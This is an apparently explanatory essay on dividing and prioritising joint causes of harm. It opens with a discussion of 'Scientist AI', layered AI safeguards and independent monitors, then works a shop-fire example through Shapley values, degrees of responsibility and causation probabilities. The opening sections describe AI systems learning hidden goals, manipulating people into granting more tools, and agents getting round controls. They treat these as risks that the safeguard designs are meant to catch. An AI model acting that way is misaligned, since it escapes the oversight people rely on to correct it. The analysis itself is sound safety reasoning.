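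A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), calls "learned implicit agency" the root cause of the worries about misaligned AI. The term refers to goals that a system picks up in training but that its designers didn't specify. Systems may learn human drives by imitating human writing, and may learn to please or steer people when training rewards answers for their effects. Its remedy is to train the Predictor, the part that answers questions, on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers.

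Even here, the mathematical result is a limit on a probability:

*chance of a dangerous Predictor* ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These figures are only an illustration, since the researchers give no measured values.

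The group expects *R* to be small because a Predictor could cause these harms only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and few Predictors would do that by chance. It expects *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations are plausible, but the limit depends on them. A system might also have internal beliefs that it can't express in words, and the group accepts that its design only partly solves this problem.

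The result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or the safety of agents that other people build around the Predictor. So the root cause is a cause of one kind of harm. A Predictor without hidden goals could still fail to recognise a danger if the data contained too little information about it.

Dung and Mai also object that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, whatever its designers intended, and that a very intelligent chatbot might manipulate people into giving it more tools. Bengio and colleagues answer that their training gives the Predictor no reason to manipulate anyone. That is a good answer if the training works as they hope, but it doesn't address how much capability might be lost. If Scientist AI turns out to be much less capable than ordinary models, most companies will keep building agents, and its safety will do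 little to reduce the total risk unless they at least use it as a check on those agents.

### Scientist AI as one layer

Bengio has also described Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) combine it with controls on an agent's tools and permissions, independent checks, monitoring, and human approval for important decisions. They say that incidents often result from interacting failures at several levels, and they call Scientist AI and the other controls complementary.

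If an agent proposed to install a software update, the Predictor would estimate how likely the update is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Other checks would establish whether the agent had permission and was working on the right system. The software around the agent could then allow the update, restrict it, request a new plan or refer the decision to a person. Lu and Bengio also suggest a separate monitor that receives records of the agent's actions but that the agent cannot influence. This is a sensible way to avoid a shared condition, because an agent that got round one control would not automatically get round the monitor too.

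The layers can still share weaknesses. If several checks relied on the same Predictor, its mistakes would affect all of them. The 2025 proposal to guard one Scientist AI with another has a similar problem. The guard would address a different question, whether releasing an answer could cause harm, but two systems with the same design and data would probably share some blind spots.

AI companies also favour using several kinds of safeguard. According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. In 2026, Anthropic's Amodei proposed tests, a government power to block models, and a waiting period, but the last two depend on the tests. If the tests miss a danger, the government has no reason to block the model, and the waiting period will probably pass without anyone finding a problem.

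### Harms that get past working safeguards

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defence in depth is helpful but unlikely to be sufficient on its own. The approach focuses on accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and is not generally enough to manage more complex systemic risks. The 2026 edition similarly says that layers may play less of a role in managing systemic risks, such as AI's effects on jobs and human autonomy.

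In the calculation with three safeguards, the harm happened only when all of them failed. Many systemic harms don't work this way. Suppose 1,000 companies each replace a tenth of their staff with AI systems. The systems do what their owners want, nobody misuses them, and every safeguard works. Thousands of people may still be unable to find work. Making the safeguards more reliable, or removing a condition they share, would not help these people, because no safeguard failed. For the same reason, perfect safeguards against disobedient systems would not prevent the gradual disempowerment that aligned systems can cause.

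A defender of layering could answer that society can have layers too, such as retraining, unemployment insurance and competition law. Defence in depth for AI does include controls outside the model, and these measures could make the harm much smaller. But they affect what happens to people after companies adopt AI, so a developer can't provide them by adding another check to its system. They can also fail for the same reason. If AI reduced employment so much that income tax receipts collapsed, a government might be unable to pay for retraining or unemployment insurance just when people needed both.

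## Dividing responsibility among joint causes and choosing which to fix

A government that can't pay for every measure has to choose among them, and a court that finds several causes of one loss may have to divide liability for it. The same probabilities can lead to different rankings of the causes for these two tasks.

Suppose a shop burns down in a given year if its heater overheats (X) and the tenant has stacked boxes against it (Y), or if faulty wiring starts a fire (Z). The landlord has to service the heater, and an electrician installed the wiring. X, Y and Z are independent, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, which are far too high for a real shop but keep the arithmetic simple.

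X and Y coincide with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The shop survives if they don't coincide and the wiring is sound, which has probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The risk of fire is therefore 0.24.

| Condition removed | Risk left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| X (overheating) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Y (boxes) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Z (wiring) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The reductions add up to 0.42, which is more than the whole risk, just as the shares for smoking and asbestos added up to more than 100 per cent. Each reduction correctly measures what one fix would achieve alone, but the reductions can't be used to divide a bill among those responsible.

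### Splitting the whole risk

The Shapley value gives shares that do add up. If we remove the causes one at a time, we can credit each with the resulting fall in risk. That credit depends on the order of removal, so a cause's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of removal | Credit to X | Credit to Y | Credit to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 |
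| X, Z, Y | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Y, Z, X | 0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.047 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 0.24. Whichever of X and Y is removed second gets no credit, because the first removal has already broken their set.

As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, the Shapley value comes from economics, where it was meant to divide a surplus that several producers had created together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 and showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable causes get equal shares, a cause that never changes the risk gets nothing, and the shares for two separate losses can be added.

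If the shop is worth £1 million, the expected loss is £240,000 a year. Under this rule, the landlord and the tenant would each pay about £96,700 into a fund to cover it, and the electrician would pay about £46,700. Courts face similar problems. According to *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage each person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that it gave reasonable results.

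One objection is that the shares depend on how finely somebody describes the causes. Suppose the heater overheats only when its thermostat has failed and its vent is blocked, and an investigator lists these as two conditions. The set now has three members, and the tenant's share drops from 0.097 to 0.064, although nothing about the shop has changed. A court can answer that it is dividing a bill among people and should therefore count the landlord as one party, however many things were wrong with the heater. That works for lawsuits, but a scientist dividing a disease among its causes has no parties to count.

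The shares also depend on whether we are dividing the expected loss or the power to prevent the harm. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, call a group "forward responsible" if its members can together guarantee that the harm won't happen and no smaller group within it could. If each of the three people fully controls one condition, the two such groups are the landlord with the electrician and the tenant with the electrician. If a group scores 1 when it can guarantee safety and 0 when it can't, the Shapley value gives the electrician two thirds and the other two a sixth each. The electrician accounts for about a fifth of the expected loss but has most of the power to guarantee safety. An insurer would want the shares of expected loss, but a regulator deciding whose cooperation is essential would want the shares of power.

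*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* cites the philosopher Cooper's 1968 argument that collective responsibility cannot always be divided among the members of a group. Joint causes give this view some support. When a fire needed both the heater and the boxes, no part of the damage can be attributed to the heater alone, so splitting it equally is a convention. But somebody has to pay for the damage, and a convention that treats similar cases the same way is better than none.

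Another convention is to divide the total using one chosen order of removal instead of averaging over all of them, as Mason and Tu (2008) do in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. If the order is X, Y, Z, the landlord's share is 0.19 and the tenant's is zero. A single order may suit causes that really do follow one another, such as poverty leading to poor diet and then to illness, but in the shop it would assign the tenant no share merely for coming second.

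### How decisive each cause was in one fire

So far, the Shapley value has covered every fire the shop might have, but after an actual fire, people usually want to know how much a particular condition mattered to that fire. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a "degree of responsibility" of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because switching any one of their votes would change the result. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch first, so each has a degree of 1/6.

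| Conditions present | Probability | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, but not Z | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0.01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Z, but not both X and Y | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros in the bottom row depend on a correction to the definition of a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. In the example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots, which has the same structure as the shop fire. Under the early definition that Chockler and Halpern used, A is a cause because the death would have depended on A if B had fired and C had not. That takes two changes, so A would have a degree of responsibility of 1/3. By the same reasoning, a landlord whose heater overheated in an empty corner would be a third responsible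 for a fire that the wiring started. Halpern thinks it is wrong to call A a cause, and both of the later definitions he describes avoid that result.

Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting. Suppose each person knows only the probabilities of the other two conditions. Then a landlord who lets the heater overheat has a degree of blame of 0.39, a tenant who stacks the boxes has 0.49, and an electrician who leaves a fault has 0.90. The electrician had the smallest Shapley share but has the highest degree of blame, because the degree of blame is calculated assuming the careless act has happened. Bad wiring is rare, but when it occurs it almost always determines the outcome.

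The usual complaint about the degree of responsibility is that it isn't divided among joint causes as their number grows. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election all have a degree of 1. If the fire had needed 50 conditions, each would also have a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern accept the point, and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name and that a definition based on the Shapley value might distinguish the two elections. Their measure is a poor way to divide damages, but it correctly shows that removing any one of the 50 conditions would have prevented the fire.

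Another of Chockler and Halpern's examples is less successful. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose weighting the causes so that the first person bears more. But removing either load would have prevented the collapse without any other change, so by their own definition each person has a degree of 1 and the weights make no difference. The weights would help if the porch could hold only 99 pounds, because either load would then be enough to collapse it. The weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

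The measure seems to match how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than two rivals did, including a simple "would it have happened otherwise?" test. But the experiment tested people's judgements, and the law sometimes departs from them. If two stones hit a $100 bottle at once and either alone would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that American courts can still make one thrower pay the full $100 if the other cannot pay, much as the Wisconsin court made the railway pay in *Kingston*.

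### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Often nobody knows exactly which conditions were present. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, deal with this by turning "necessary" and "sufficient" into probabilities:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the condition, given that both the condition and the harm occurred.
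- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the condition would have produced the harm, given that neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the harm would happen with the condition and would not happen without it.

For X, the risk of fire is 0.43 when the heater overheats and 0.05 when it doesn't. PN is (0.43 − 0.05) / 0.43, or about 0.88. The same formula gives the attributable fraction for the insulation workers. PS is (0.43 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.40, which is the chance that the boxes are there. PNS is the difference between the two risks.

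| Condition | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (overheating) | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Y (boxes) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Z (wiring) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A lawyer arguing about a past fire needs the probability of necessity (PN), while an inspector judging how dangerous it would be to leave the heater unserviced in a shop that hasn't burned needs the probability of sufficiency (PS). Removing either cause lowers the probability of fire by 0.19, but the wiring (Y) has a slightly higher PN than overheating (X) because overheating is more common and so is more often present by chance when the wiring starts the fire.

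PN can be used to calculate compensation. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying made the difference, which suggests that Joe owes $100 of the $300 a cold costs. The method fails for joint causes. Suppose investigators know that the heater overheated beside the boxes but can't tell whether the wiring also failed. PN is then 0.95 for the heater and 0.95 for the boxes, so charging the person responsible for each one 95 per cent of the loss would collect almost twice the total.

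A more basic objection is that nobody can observe these probabilities, since the same shop can't both have and not have an overheating heater. Tian and Pearl show that the simple formula for PN assumes that no hidden factor affects both the condition and the harm, and that the condition never prevents the harm. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that the assumptions behind such estimates may not hold in practice.

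Weaker assumptions still limit the possible values of PN. Without the second assumption, PN for X lies between 0.88 and 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow such ranges.

Combining experiments with ordinary records can give an even better estimate. In Tian and Pearl's invented example, 16 in 1,000 patients die when given a drug in an experiment, and 14 in 1,000 die without it. From these figures alone, the drug seems to have been necessary for only 12.5 per cent of deaths among those who took it. But outside the experiment, where half the patients choose the drug, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users do. The non-users' deaths come to 14 in 1,000 of all patients, which is also how many would die if nobody took the drug. So no users would have died without it, and PN, the probability that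 the drug was necessary for a user's death, is 100 per cent, apart from sampling error.

### The biggest fix and the next small step

In the shop, removing X entirely does far more than removing Z. But most projects only make a condition a little less likely, so this comparison doesn't show that the next hour of work should go to the landlord's heater.

Engineers measure the effect of a small change with Birnbaum importance. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines it as the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the system's success or failure depends on it. X is critical when the boxes are present and the wiring is sound, which has probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Z is critical when X and Y don't both occur, which has probability 0.8. These figures match the PNS figures because both measures here give the probability that one condition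 decides whether the shop burns.

| Condition | Risk saved per percentage point | Points available | Risk saved by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (overheating) | 0.0038 | 50 | 0.19 |
| Y (boxes) | 0.00475 | 40 | 0.19 |
| Z (wiring) | 0.008 | 5 | 0.04 |

Cutting the chance of the wiring fault by one percentage point lowers the risk more than twice as much as cutting the chance of overheating by one point. But the chance of the wiring fault can fall by only five points, while the chance of overheating can fall by fifty. The fix that would remove most of the risk may therefore differ from the one where the next unit of effort does the most good, and two people who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. Critch could be right to want more researchers working on conflict between AI systems even if Christiano is right that alignment would remove most of the danger.

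Birnbaum's small steps also give the Shapley value a practical meaning. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) describes Owen's result that Shapley values can be found by adding up Birnbaum importance as all the probabilities change together. If the shop's three probabilities shrink to zero in proportion, and each condition is credited with the drop in risk that it produces, the credits are again 0.097, 0.097 and 0.047. The Shapley shares thus describe a programme that works on all three conditions at the same pace, but most people choosing a fix don't have such a programme in mind.

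### Cost, chance of success and neglect

The choice of which cause to fix also depends on how much each percentage point costs to remove. If £1,000 of servicing takes five points off X and £1,000 of rewiring takes one point off Z, the servicing saves 0.019 and the rewiring 0.008, even though each point off Z saves more than each point off X. The money does more good on the heater whenever it would take at least 2.1 times as many points off X as off Z.

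Projects can also fail. Suppose the landlord has already started one that may remove X, and there is money for a second project that is sure to remove either Y or Z.

| Chance that X goes | Extra risk saved by removing Y | Extra risk saved by removing Z |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 75% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 90% | 0.019 | 0.049 |

If the first project is less than 75 per cent likely to succeed, the second should back it up by targeting the other cause in the same set. Above 75 per cent, the second should target the separate route. The same threshold applies if the second project might also fail, as long as it is equally likely to succeed against Y or Z and its success doesn't depend on the first project's. This independence would be lost if, for example, a landlord and a tenant each ran one of the projects and both relied on the same incompetent fire inspector.

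People choosing where to work often look for problems that others neglect. This can mislead them when causes are joint, because progress on one makes the other less urgent to fix and makes an alternative route to the harm more urgent. Suppose others have halved the probability that the heater overheats, while nobody has done anything about the boxes. Removing the boxes would now reduce the probability of harm by only 0.095 instead of 0.19, because the work on the heater has already halved the danger from the two together. Removing Z, the alternative route, would reduce it by 0.045, slightly more than before.

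Neglect still matters because a neglected cause can be cheaper to fix. If the landlord has done all the cheap servicing and the next step is a new heating system, a sign telling the tenant where not to put boxes may be much better value, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements to how the tenant stores things. A person who finds a neglected cause should check that easy improvements are available.

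### Routes that nobody has listed

All these figures assume that the shop can burn in only two ways. If there is an unknown third way, independent of the others, with a probability of 0.1, the total risk rises to 0.316. Removing X then leaves a risk of 0.145, which is a cut of 54 per cent instead of 79 per cent. The absolute reductions in risk from removing X, Y or Z all shrink by a tenth, so their ranking doesn't change, and someone choosing only among these three fixes can ignore the third way.

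The unknown route does matter to someone considering a general measure. Suppose sprinklers would put out half of all fires, however they started. With only the two known routes, sprinklers save 0.12, less than the 0.19 from fixing the heater. They save more than fixing the heater once the unknown route has a probability above about 0.12. At that point about 28 per cent of fires would fit neither known route, so an owner with records of many similar shops could check whether the actual share is higher or lower. No such records exist for a harm that has never happened, so a planner who is unsure whether the list of routes is complete has a reason to pay extra for protection that works against several routes.

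### When to concentrate and when to split

Whether to concentrate on one joint cause depends largely on how the returns change as more effort goes into it. Suppose each unit of work lowers either X or Y by ten points, and four units are available.

| Use of the four units | Risk of fire |
|---|---|
| All on Y | 0.050 |
| All on X | 0.088 |
| Two on each | 0.107 |

Splitting the four units between X and Y is the worst of these choices. Each point taken off Y reduces the harm by the same amount, but it also makes reducing X less useful, so the reason to finish removing Y grows as the work proceeds. Y is the better choice here because four units are enough to remove it completely.

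Now suppose that each unit instead halves whichever probability it goto, so the first units achieve the most. Units on X and Y are then interchangeable, since halving either probability halves the chance that they coincide, but the split between the two routes still affects the total risk. Four units on X leave a risk of 0.062, four on Z leave 0.203, and three on X with one on Z leave 0.049, the lowest possible. The first two units should go to X or Y, because they cut the chance of that combination from 0.2 to 0.05, the same as the wiring fault. The remaining units should be split equally between the two routes.

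Returns can fall even faster. If the first unit on a condition halves it and further units do nothing, the best use of two units is to put one on X and one on Y. That leaves a risk of 0.0975, compared with 0.145 if both go to X and 0.1225 if one goes to X and the other to Z. Concentrating on a single joint cause is therefore best when someone can remove it completely with reasonable effort. Splitting is better when the last part of each cause is very hard to remove, or when much of the risk comes from another route.

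In the extreme case, every condition can cause the harm alone and most of them are usually present. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* models people seeking redress for decisions made by algorithms, who must get past 11 barriers in three layers. In a version where the barriers tend to occur together, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeed. Removing the most important layer raises that only to 4.5 per cent, while removing barriers in all the layers raises it to 96.8 per cent. The paper also calculates Shapley shares for its main model, and the largest, 11 per cent, is for people's lack of legal knowledge. Teaching them the law and changing nothing else would help hardly anyone in that model, because the other ten barriers would remain.
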